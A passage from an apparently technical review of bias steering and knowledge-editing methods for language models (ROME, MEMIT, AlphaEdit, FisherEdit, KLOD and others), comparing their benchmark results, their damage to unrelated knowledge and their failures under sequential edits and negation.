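A vector can also lower a bias score by changing the wrong outputs. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2025) compared bias steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models and found a difference that aggregate scores hid. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

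Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning that they vary much more along some directions than others. Unrelated behaviours would then share directions, and a single vector would change them together. Weighting movement by direction should help most in this case, but the gap between COAST and Slerp is small on instruction-tuned models, so there is little reason to expect it to solve the problem.

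Results for bias steering look better in *Shifting Perspectives*, where Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used part of a bias benchmark called BBQ to build eight vectors for biases such as age, gender and race. The vectors improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third, and they affected MMLU scores less than the other three methods tested. This is good evidence that steering can reduce bias without much loss of general knowledge. But MMLU scores don't show whether the vectors suppressed the stereotyped answers or unrelated ones, so these results are compatible with the problem Raedler and colleagues found.

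## Editing a stored fact with the smallest change to the weights

A steering vector works only while an engineer keeps adding it to the model's activations, and it affects the output whatever the topic. Editing a fact requires a permanent and much narrower change to the weights. For example, an engineer might want a model to place the Space Needle in Paris without changing where it places any other landmark. Locate-then-edit methods pick a weight matrix that seems to hold the fact and calculate the change to it directly, instead of training the model on examples.

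### A layer as a memory

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. The feed-forward part multiplies its input by one matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result. This gives a vector k, which it multiplies by a second matrix W. The model adds the product Wk to its running activation.

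Meng and colleagues treat the matrix W as a memory. The key k encodes a subject, such as the Space Needle, when the model reaches the last token of its name. The value v = Wk encodes what the model has stored about that subject. If the keys had length 1 and were perpendicular, W = Σ vkᵀ would return every value exactly, and an engineer could rewrite one value without changing the others. Real keys overlap, so changing W to alter one key's value usually alters other values too, and the editing problem is to keep those other changes small.

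### Finding the layer

Meng and colleagues use causal tracing to choose a layer. They run a prompt normally and record every activation. They then run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In a third run they keep the noise but restore one of the recorded activations, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise on "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%.

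Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts it predicted correctly, and found that noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They therefore edit the feed-forward part of layer 18, near the centre of this effect.

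### ROME, from key to edit

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), first computes the Space Needle's key, a vector k. Because k depends on the words before the name, they put short random texts in front of the name, record k at its last token each time, and take the average, k*.

Next, an optimiser searches for a value vector, v*, that makes "Paris" likely after "The Space Needle is located in the city of" when v* replaces Wk*. The search also penalises changes, measured by KL divergence, in the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model doesn't start treating the tower as a different kind of thing. No weights change during this search.

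The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C is the second-moment matrix of the keys. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. Each row of the change is an instance of the first section's formula for the cheapest change, with k* in place of d. The cost it minimises is the average squared disturbance to one coordinate of the other values. Every row is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k*, which is what "rank-one" means.

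A small example has one row and keys with two coordinates. Among the other keys, the square of the first coordinate averages 1, the square of the second averages 0.01, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The Space Needle's key is (0.6, 0.8), and the row's output for it has to rise by 1. The shortest change that achieves this is (0.6, 0.8), with an average squared disturbance of 0.37. ROME's change is about (0.01, 1.24). It is 24% longer, but its average squared disturbance is about 24 times smaller because it is almost entirely in the second coordinate, which is usually small in the other keys.

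### What one edit did

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements. For each edit, they checked whether the model now found the new answer more likely than the true one, both on the original prompt and on paraphrases. They also checked whether the model kept the old answer for neighbouring subjects where it is still correct, which is usually called specificity or locality. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, for instance, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The table shows results for single edits to GPT-2 XL.

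| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred on paraphrases | True answer preferred for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Capping the weight changes protected neighbouring facts, but the edit then often failed on a rephrased question. ROME did well on both. An older test, zsRE, checks randomly chosen facts instead of neighbouring ones. On that test, even plain fine-tuning seemed to do almost no damage, and Meng and colleagues conclude that checking random facts is a poor way to detect damage.

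These scores missed some damage. Fifteen volunteers who compared text from ROME with text from the capped fine-tuning were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The new value affects everything the model says about the subject, but the penalty on the "is a" prompt covers only one sentence about it.

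ROME's mathematical guarantee is also limited to the smallest average disturbance at the output of one matrix, which isn't necessarily the least damage to the model. The average is taken over the 100,000 keys that Meng and colleagues use to estimate C, which come from the tokens of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. The output for a rare key can still change a lot, and the formula doesn't include what later layers do with the altered output.

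### Many facts and a softer constraint

ROME handles one fact at a time, and repeating it thousands of times works badly. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write many facts at once. Requiring every new value to be exact could force very large changes, especially when two subjects have similar keys but need different values. MEMIT instead minimises

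(squared error on the new facts) + λ · (average squared disturbance to old keys).

As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts it, ROME and MEMIT share one objective, but ROME treats the new fact as an equality constraint and MEMIT as a least-squares term. Let the columns of K be the new keys and the columns of R the gaps between their desired and current values. The solution is then

Δ = R Kᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

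For a single fact, this is ROME's change multiplied by s/(λ + s), where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. In the example above, s is about 64, so setting λ to 10 would achieve 87% of the requested change and reduce the disturbance by a quarter. Meng and colleagues typically set λ to 15,000, which in effect assumes that the layer already holds 15,000 associations as important as each new one.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step because changing one layer alters the keys in the next. The formula therefore gives the best change to each matrix in turn, but the six changes together may not be the best combination.

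After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of their paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, it gave the true answer the higher probability 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50%, or chance level, on all three measures. With only a few edits, though, ROME's exact constraint made the new facts carry over to paraphrases slightly better than MEMIT's compromise did.

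### Editing in the null space

Storing new facts with MEMIT can still damage old knowledge. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by allowing only weight changes in the null space of the old keys. If K₀ holds the keys to preserve and the change Δ to the weights W satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the outputs for those keys stay the same however large Δ is.

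To find these directions, Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the sampled keys use its direction. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they treat every direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 or less as unused. A matrix P projects each change onto those unused directions. AlphaEdit then minimises the sum of the error on the new facts, the disturbance to facts from earlier edits, and the squared length of the change.

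In the small example, suppose the cut-off counts the second coordinate as unused. Without the length penalty, AlphaEdit's change would be (0, 1.25), almost the same as ROME's. AlphaEdit's change leaves the first coordinate alone but still causes an average squared disturbance of 0.016, because the second coordinate isn't completely unused. If the Space Needle's key were (1, 0), AlphaEdit couldn't make the edit.

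Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiment with the released code.

| Method, after 2,000 CounterFact edits | New answer preferred | Preferred on paraphrases | True answer preferred for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
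| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, repeated by Suresh and Hariharan | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the main results, but not a separate score for how consistent the model's longer texts were with the edits. AlphaEdit is clearly better than MEMIT here, but the neighbours' score still fell by more than 20 points, though the method is supposed to leave preserved knowledge unchanged. The proof covers only the sampled keys, which may not include those for a neighbouring landmark, and it treats small eigenvalues as zero. When AlphaEdit changes several layers, an edit to an early layer can also alter the keys that reach a later one, and the later layer's projection doesn't account for that change.

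Suresh and Hariharan found that performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, report that weight editing in general causes wider losses of ability, and that retrieving the new fact when it is needed to answer a question works better.

The null-space projection may not be what makes AlphaEdit work. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the projection matrix for Llama-3-8B was close to the identity, so it removed little from the edits. Only a few dozen directions exceeded the cut-off for removal. Switching the projection off barely affected the scores over 1,000 edits, whereas making the length penalty very weak caused the edits to grow out of control. Lowering the cut-off to remove more directions protected neighbours better but made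 the edits fail more often, evidently because new facts need some of the directions that old facts use.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Kwon and colleagues in the first section, where changing the text used to compute the second-moment matrix made a very large difference to AlphaEdit's maths score. But they made 20,000 edits to a different model. A projection that hardly matters over 1,000 edits might matter a great deal over 20,000, as small disturbances add up.

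### Keeping output probabilities still

Users see the model's outputs rather than its keys and values, so several methods define a minimal edit by how little it changes output probabilities.

MEND, which dates from 2021, trains a separate network to do the editing. The network takes the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning would make for a new fact and modifies it. It is trained to make the edited model give the new answer while keeping the model's outputs on unrelated inputs close to what they were, as measured by KL divergence. An edit then takes about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME, but training the network takes hours or days. The network may not work as well on facts or inputs unlike those it was trained on.

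The MEND results here all come from a rival team, Meng and colleagues. When they used MEND to make single edits to GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer 99.1% of the time but kept the true answer for neighbours only 37.9% of the time. Retraining MEND on CounterFact raised its paraphrase score from 65.4% to 97.0% but cut its neighbours' score to 5.5%. A penalty for changing the output on unrelated inputs probably does little to protect closely related ones. In the MEMIT experiments, MEND's performance declined rapidly from about six simultaneous edits. At 10,000 edits its neighbours' score was high, at 83.0%, but only because it had left the model almost unchanged.

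FisherEdit, published in October 2026, keeps the direct calculation but prices each weight separately. For new keys K, gaps R and earlier edits' keys Kₚ, it minimises

|ΔK − R|² + |ΔKₚ|² + λ Σ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ².

The Fisher value Fᵢⱼ is the average squared slope of the model's loss with respect to one weight, so the penalty is larger for changing a weight that strongly affects predictions. Yang and colleagues derive the penalty by applying to weights the same small-change approximation to KL divergence that Entesari and colleagues used for steering vectors.

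The full Fisher matrix is too large to compute for a language model, so FisherEdit keeps only its diagonal. The diagonal doesn't capture how changes to different weights can offset each other. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the change (1, −0.8) had a penalty of 0.36. With only the diagonal entries, its penalty would be 1.64, and the change (1, 0) would look better. FisherEdit uses 1,000 MMLU questions to represent everything other than the edited fact. The link to KL therefore holds only for small changes and for inputs like those questions, and it leaves out interactions between weights.

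After about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, FisherEdit scored 75.7% on neighbours and AlphaEdit scored 73.3%. That lead mostly disappeared when Yang and colleagues repeated the test with three random orderings of the edits, which gave averages of 73.9% and 73.8%. FisherEdit still scored higher on paraphrases, at 92.7% against 90.2%. The Fisher values do seem to help, since replacing them all with 1 lowered the score on neighbours by about three points. Preparing the Fisher values took 18 minutes, while AlphaEdit's preparation took almost 11 hours.

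### Changing one word's probability

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, August 2026) returns to fine-tuning but changes its objective. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the target word's probability towards 1 and doesn't control what happens to the other words. KLOD stops pushing once the target reaches a set probability, usually 85%. It also penalises changes to the relative probabilities of all the other words at that position and to the predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

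Suppose the original model gives "Seattle" 90%, "Portland" 6% and "Paris" 4%. A perfect KLOD edit would give "Paris" 85%, "Seattle" 14.1% and "Portland" 0.9%, so "Seattle" would still be 15 times as likely as "Portland". This is also the distribution with the least KL divergence from the original of any that gives "Paris" 85%, by the same reasoning as in Khalifa and colleagues' example about female characters.

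Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B by training one matrix in layer 22. Their locality score measures how often the model's prediction on an unrelated prompt stays the same. This is stricter than the neighbours' score in the earlier tables, which requires only that the true answer remain more likely than the edited one.

| Method, after 3,000 CounterFact edits | New answer given | Given on paraphrases | Unrelated predictions unchanged |
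|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| KLOD without the penalty on earlier positions | 99.6% | 52.1% | 41.3% |
| KLOD without the penalty on non-target words | 99.7% | 52.7% | 9.2% |

Most of the improvement came from protecting the non-target words. KLOD did worse on paraphrases than ordinary fine-tuning, but it did better when the target probability was raised to nearly 100%, scoring 62.4% on paraphrases and 19.5% on locality. The size of the benefit also depends on the facts being edited. On zsRE, where the new answers were already more likely under the model, ordinary fine-tuning left 51% of unrelated predictions unchanged, while KLOD left 86% unchanged.

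KLOD's penalties apply only to the prompts that state the edited facts, not to a separate sample of unrelated prompts, so its objective does not guarantee stability elsewhere. Even so, the average KL divergence at the answers to unrelated prompts fell from 10.1 with ordinary fine-tuning to 1.1 with KLOD. This is fairly good evidence that keeping probabilities stable on the edited prompts also helps on others, although more than half of the unrelated CounterFact predictions still changed.

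### Is the located layer the right one?

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the idea that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing linked it to a layer and how well ROME worked when applied there. The two measures were almost uncorrelated in most layers and slightly negatively correlated (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

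These numbers are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came on a task designed to imitate tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name.

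The ROME paper offers a partial defence. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL at different layers and tokens, and found that edits generalised best to paraphrases when made at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 18, the location that tracing identified on average. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, an edit in one layer could override a fact stored in another. Hase and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, and they also accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of feed-forward layers at the subject's last token.

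So tracing seems to help explain how models recall facts in general, but not which layer to edit for a particular fact. Later work has largely chosen the layer by trial. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) tests ROME layer by layer on a model with a different architecture, and cites Hase and colleagues' result as a reason for testing this way. In Llama-3-8B, FisherEdit changes layers 4 to 8 and KLOD changes layer 22, and both insert more than 99% of the new facts.

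ROME's formula finds the least disruptive change to one matrix, but it can't be used to compare that change with an edit elsewhere in the model. Each layer has its own keys and its own C, and the same squared disturbance can have very different effects on the output depending on how many layers follow. An edit to layer 18 is therefore minimal for that layer, by ROME's measure, but editing a different layer might have made the same correction with less damage.

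## What knowledge edits damage

ROME's formula limits the average disturbance at the output of one matrix, but users notice only wrong answers. Researchers use four standard tests to find them. When models have to write their own answers, weight editing does much worse on these tests than early results suggested.

### Four tests and one birthplace

Suppose an engineer edits a model to give Marie Curie's birthplace as Vienna instead of Warsaw. Ren and colleagues score an edit like this in four ways.

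| Test | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the edited prompt gets the new answer | Marie Curie was born in the city of | Vienna |
| Generalisation: a rewording gets it too | What was Marie Curie's birthplace? | Vienna |
| Locality: unrelated answers stay as they were | Where was Albert Einstein born? | Ulm |
| Portability: answers that depend on the new fact follow it | In which country was Marie Curie born? | Austria |

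Locality and portability conflict. An edit that moves Curie's birthplace to Vienna could score perfectly on locality by changing the answer to a single prompt, but the model would then place her birth in both Vienna and Poland. A more forceful edit might change the country too, but also her profession. The edit should change her country of birth but not the fields of her two Nobel Prizes. Yet a locate-then-edit method stores one new value at the last token of her name, and that value affects every answer about her.

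### What the right minimal edit would be

Ripple effects are the further changes that an edit should cause. Some are hard to determine even in principle. For example, Curie named polonium after Poland, her native country. If an edit changes her birthplace to Vienna to correct a mistake, the model should still say that polonium was named after Poland, because there is plenty of independent evidence for that. If the edit describes an imaginary world in which she was born in Vienna, perhaps it shouldn't. Many benchmark edits are deliberately false, so the benchmark's makers have to choose between these readings.

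Logicians have studied a similar problem called belief revision. In the standard theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, someone who accepts a new belief should stay consistent and give up as few old beliefs as possible. Suppose a person believes that Curie was born in Poland, that Vienna is in Austria, and that nobody is born in two countries. If they then learn that she was born in Vienna, they can restore consistency by dropping any one of the three, so giving up as few beliefs as possible doesn't determine which one to drop.

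The theory fills this gap by ranking how firmly the person holds each belief. Under a sensible ranking, the person gives up the belief that Curie was born in Poland, because moving Vienna to another country would also change the country of birth of everyone else born there. Weight-editing formulas have no such ranking. They minimise the average change to other outputs, even when those outputs should change, so the right edit will often be larger than the smallest one.

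### From one edit to a hundred

Many earlier studies scored edited models by teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks each prediction, so a mistake on the first word can't spoil the rest. Ren and colleagues instead let each model write its own answer and had a second model judge whether the answer matched the correct one. The judge agreed with people on 96% of a sample of 250 answers.

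They tested eleven methods on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, applying edits singly and in sequences. SCR and GRACE, two of the eleven, keep the original weights. SCR stores new facts as text, looks up the relevant ones when a question arrives, and adds them to the prompt. GRACE stores replacement activations for edited prompts. The table gives percentages for a version of Llama-8B trained to reason in writing before it answers. The score after a single edit comes first, followed by the score after a sequence of edits.

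| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36 → 1 | 42 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 18.0 → 0 |
| MEND | 36 → 0 | 42 → 0 | 10.5 → 0 | 15.5 → 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 → 46 | 24 → 35 | 13.5 → 8 | 8.9 → 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31 → 38 | 3 → 3 | 15.5 → 15.5 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| SCR | 85 → 90 | 84 → 90 | 15.5 → 15.5 | 41.9 → 45.3 |

The locality column evidently counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones, because an unedited model should match itself every time, yet it scores only 15.5. An edited model therefore can't reasonably be expected to score higher than 15.5.

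ROME's single edits worked only 36% of the time, whereas they almost always worked in its creators' own tests. This is partly because the edited model was a reasoning model. Ren and colleagues found that such a model could predict the right next word after an edit but then return to the old fact while reasoning, or invent an explanation to make the new fact fit. AlphaEdit did better on Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model. Its reliability there was 69.5% after the full sequence of edits, but its portability was only 8.6%.

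Most methods severely damaged core abilities. After ten edits to the reasoning model, average accuracy on reasoning tests had fallen by 2.7 points with ROME, by 8.4 points with RECT (which restricts the weight changes), and to zero with MEND. After 100 edits, it was close to zero with ROME and RECT too. AlphaEdit was the exception, with accuracy still near its original level after 100 edits. This makes it hard to accept Ren and colleagues' broader claim that weight editing consistently damages core abilities, at least for up to 100 edits.

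SCR beat every weight-editing method that Ren and colleagues tested. Three of the study's five authors also created SCR, but its lead is probably too large to explain by favourable tuning. Ren and colleagues also tested news events, but that comparison is less even because the weight-editing methods received a list of simple facts that GPT-4o had extracted from each event, while SCR received the original text.

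Retrieval makes answers slower and prompts longer, and anyone who runs the model without the store of facts gets the old answers. Still, on this evidence, an engineer who only needs current answers has little reason to edit weights. The portability test is also hard, since the model drew the right consequence less than half the time even with the new fact in the prompt.

### What gives way in a long sequence

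A study from January 2026 looks for the cause of collapse in the structure of the weight matrices. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each piece turns an input along direction vᵢ into an output along direction uᵢ, and the singular value σᵢ gives its strength. In the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B, a few pieces are much stronger than the rest. Zhang and colleagues kept only the strongest pieces, whose singular values added up to at most 5% of the total. The model still reached about 63% of its original score on four language-understanding tasks. These tasks offer only a few possible answers, so some of that score may come from guessing.

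They then sorted the pieces by strength, divided them into ten groups of equal total strength, and added the same amount of random noise to one group at a time. Noise in the two strongest groups sharply lowered the model's scores, while noise in the three weakest barely affected them. A change of a given size can therefore be harmless or very damaging, depending on its direction.

Sequential editing did change the strong directions. Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and general ability held up for about ten rounds, then fell quickly and had almost disappeared by round 20. By then, the leading singular vectors were nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

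The timing is weaker evidence of a cause than the noise experiment. Zhang and colleagues' overall measure of how well the strongest part of the matrix had survived dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the scores were already falling. In the noise experiment, they changed the directions themselves and saw the scores change as a result.

### Which correct facts are easiest to corrupt

Ripple tests check a list of related facts chosen in advance, so they can miss damage elsewhere. To look for wider damage, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a graph of 432,562 facts linking about 100,000 people, places and things. They taught four models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training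 only a small low-rank addition to its weights, so their results may not carry over to ROME or MEMIT.

In all four models, a fact that the model already knew was more likely to break if many other facts in the graph shared its answer. False facts about these popular answers also seemed to cause more errors elsewhere, though the pattern was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B. Confusion between similar names explained very few of the errors. Pairs with very similar names had a 64% error rate, but they made up less than 1% of all pairs.

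Popular answers may be fragile partly because they are easy to guess. A model can correctly output "United States" without having learned the fact in question, and an update could easily overturn a lucky guess. The measure can't rule this out because it counts how often the answer appears in the graph and doesn't test how well the model has learned the whole fact.

The damage is also surprisingly large. On Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of correct answers one step away from the false fact became wrong, as did 75% of those five steps away. The graph is so well connected that five steps can reach almost any part of it. Such a small decline with distance looks more like general damage to factual recall than a ripple effect from the edit, although Zhang and colleagues used a set of 50 unrelated questions to check for general collapse.

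Choosing some facts as anchors and penalising any KL divergence from the original model's answers to them reduced the damage. On Qwen3.5-9B, the share of correct answers lost, averaged over all five distances, fell from 79.8% without anchors to 68.0% with popular anchors, 71.6% with rare ones and 74.7% with random ones. The choice of anchors mattered even more on Gemma-4-31B in a test with 100 updates at once, where popular anchors lowered the loss from 9.3% to 6.2% but random ones raised it to 35.1%.

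### High scores for edits that ignore "not"

Reliability scores can also overstate what an edit has achieved. One benchmark edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models edited this way to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and many still answered "English". They also reversed the test by writing the negated sentence into the model and then asking the ordinary question.

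They tried nine locate-then-edit methods, with 2,000 edits each. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the edit's target word after it was edited with MEMIT. A good edit would score high in the first column of results and low in the other two.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
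| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

Language models process text from left to right, which helps explain the failure. The activation at the last token of "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", so the edit pushes the model towards "English" in both cases. Only later processing could reverse the push.

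With each of the nine methods Liu and colleagues tested, Llama-3-8B gave the target word after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time on Wiki-Counterfact. Their conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is therefore too strong. Language models also tend to handle negation badly without any editing, so some of the errors on the other datasets may not come from the edits.

In a second test, which avoided negation, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. After MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the model produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but called the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time. At least on this model, the edits often taught it to produce the new word but not to judge the matching statement true.

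Liu and colleagues blame the minimal-change objective itself. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, which alters an image very slightly so that a network mislabels it. Both look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and nothing in the objective requires that change to depend on the meaning of the sentence. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments show only that edits often fail to carry over, which could have other causes. Adding negated and true-or-false versions of a fact to the objective would test the explanation directly. If the edits then passed new tests of meaning, the problem would be what the original objective left out, rather than the small size of the change.

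### Methods that hold up after many edits

Several newer methods report stable abilities over much longer sequences. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the noise experiment, turned their finding into a filter called REVIVE. It rewrites any proposed weight change Δ in terms of the original singular directions, with coefficients

αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔvⱼ,

and deletes every coefficient that involves a strong input or output direction. The engineer decides how much of the matrix counts as strong. On zsRE, MEMIT normally breaks down in long sequences. With the filter, Llama-3-8B still gave the new answer on 83.5% of edited prompts after 10,000 edits. Zhang and colleagues report that the filter also preserves general ability substantially better, in sequences of up to 20,000 edits.

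*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents LKS, a method that edits a model's knowledge without changing its weights. LKS checks whether a prompt contains the name of an edited person or thing. If it does, LKS replaces the name's activation with a new one generated by a small network. The researchers train this network on the new fact, rewordings of it, and other facts about the same subject, with a KL penalty to keep answers about those other facts steady.

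The table shows results for Llama-2-7B when all the edits are applied at once. Each cell gives the share of edited prompts that produce the new answer, followed by the share of other answers about the same subjects that did not change.

| Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | LKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.2%, 30.0% | 97.6%, 64.9% | 100%, 78.0% |
| 1,000 | 78.7%, 27.2% | 94.0%, 35.0% | 100%, 78.8% |
| 10,000 | 38.1%, 17.3% | 12.1%, 2.0% | 97.9%, 73.7% |

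This is a stricter locality test than asking about random subjects, and LKS does well on it here. But on Mistral-7B, its second score fell to 50.4% after 10,000 edits.

Liu and colleagues also found that scores on school-level maths, sentiment analysis and simple inference barely changed after 10,000 edits with LKS, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit damaged them substantially after thousands. But LKS acts only when an edited name appears in the prompt, and a maths problem will rarely contain one, so stable scores on these tests are close to guaranteed. Other answers about the edited subjects are a better test of LKS, and around a quarter of those changed even on Llama-2.

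These results contradict the claim that many edits must ruin a model, but they don't show that the edits are good. REVIVE and LKS could each preserve general ability and still fail a test such as "is not". The LKS edits were also made all at once, so later edits couldn't overwrite earlier ones.

### Are low-variance directions fragile or safe?

Ren and colleagues also offer a theory of why weight editing causes damage. A layer's outputs vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. For each direction, the theory divides the shift that an edit causes by the usual size of the outputs along it:

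R = (size of the shift) / (root-mean-square size before the edit).

Suppose outputs typically vary by 10 units along one direction and by 0.01 along another. If an edit shifts them by 0.1 along each, R is 0.01 in the first direction and 10 in the second. A shift that looks small overall is therefore ten times as large as the typical variation in the second direction. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions can spread through later layers and that repeated edits add to them.

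This can be consistent with the methods in the previous section and the weighted norms in the first, which treat changes along rarely used directions as small, because those concern input directions and R concerns output directions. ROME's weight change has the form uvᵀ, so an ordinary input k to the edited matrix shifts the output by u(vᵀk). ROME chooses v to keep vᵀk small, which it can do by using directions that ordinary inputs rarely use. R compares the resulting shift with the ordinary variation of the outputs along u. Even a tiny shift can exceed that variation if the outputs normally vary little along u. It is still unknown whether later layers respond to the shift.

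Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a hypothesis that evidence could refute, and they don't claim that low-variance directions carry important meaning. Their main evidence that R matters for behaviour is that reliability tended to fall as typical R rose over accumulating edits. The rank correlation was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. More edits both raise R and do more damage, so R and reliability would probably be correlated even if neither affected the other.

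The measurements for single edits are a bigger problem for the theory. On Llama-3.1-8B, R was above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions at most of the measured layers, with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit alike. If a high R were enough to destroy ability, AlphaEdit should have destroyed it too, yet a closely related model kept its reasoning ability after 100 AlphaEdit edits.

The sizes of the shifts also look odd. All three methods had the same average shift at layer 20 (2.71) and at layer 30 (9.00), but at layer 31 the average was only between 0.03 and 0.53. Three different edits are unlikely to produce this pattern, so some of what Ren and colleagues measured may come from something the test runs had in common and not from the edits.

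There is more direct evidence for the other side. In their noise experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that changes in weak directions did little harm, and REVIVE relies on this finding. But those are weak directions of a weight matrix, which don't necessarily match the low-variance directions of its inputs or outputs.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, use low-variance input directions more explicitly. They find the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix of the inputs and penalise a change along each in proportion to its eigenvalue λⱼ. The resulting weight change along direction j is proportional to

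(the new fact's component along j, after removing parts reserved for earlier edits) / λⱼ.

ManiEdit makes its largest changes in directions that the new fact requires and in which ordinary inputs are weak. AlphaEdit instead penalizes changes equally in every direction it allows. ManiEdit also picks the tokens in a long text that it can edit with the smallest penalty.

After ManiEdit made 500 edits in sequence, each inserting a passage of ordinary text, the model's general ability was within 1–2% of the original on most of six tasks. With the other methods tested, it collapsed within 100 to 200 edits. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that changes in low-variance input directions are especially dangerous. But ManiEdit differs from those methods in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

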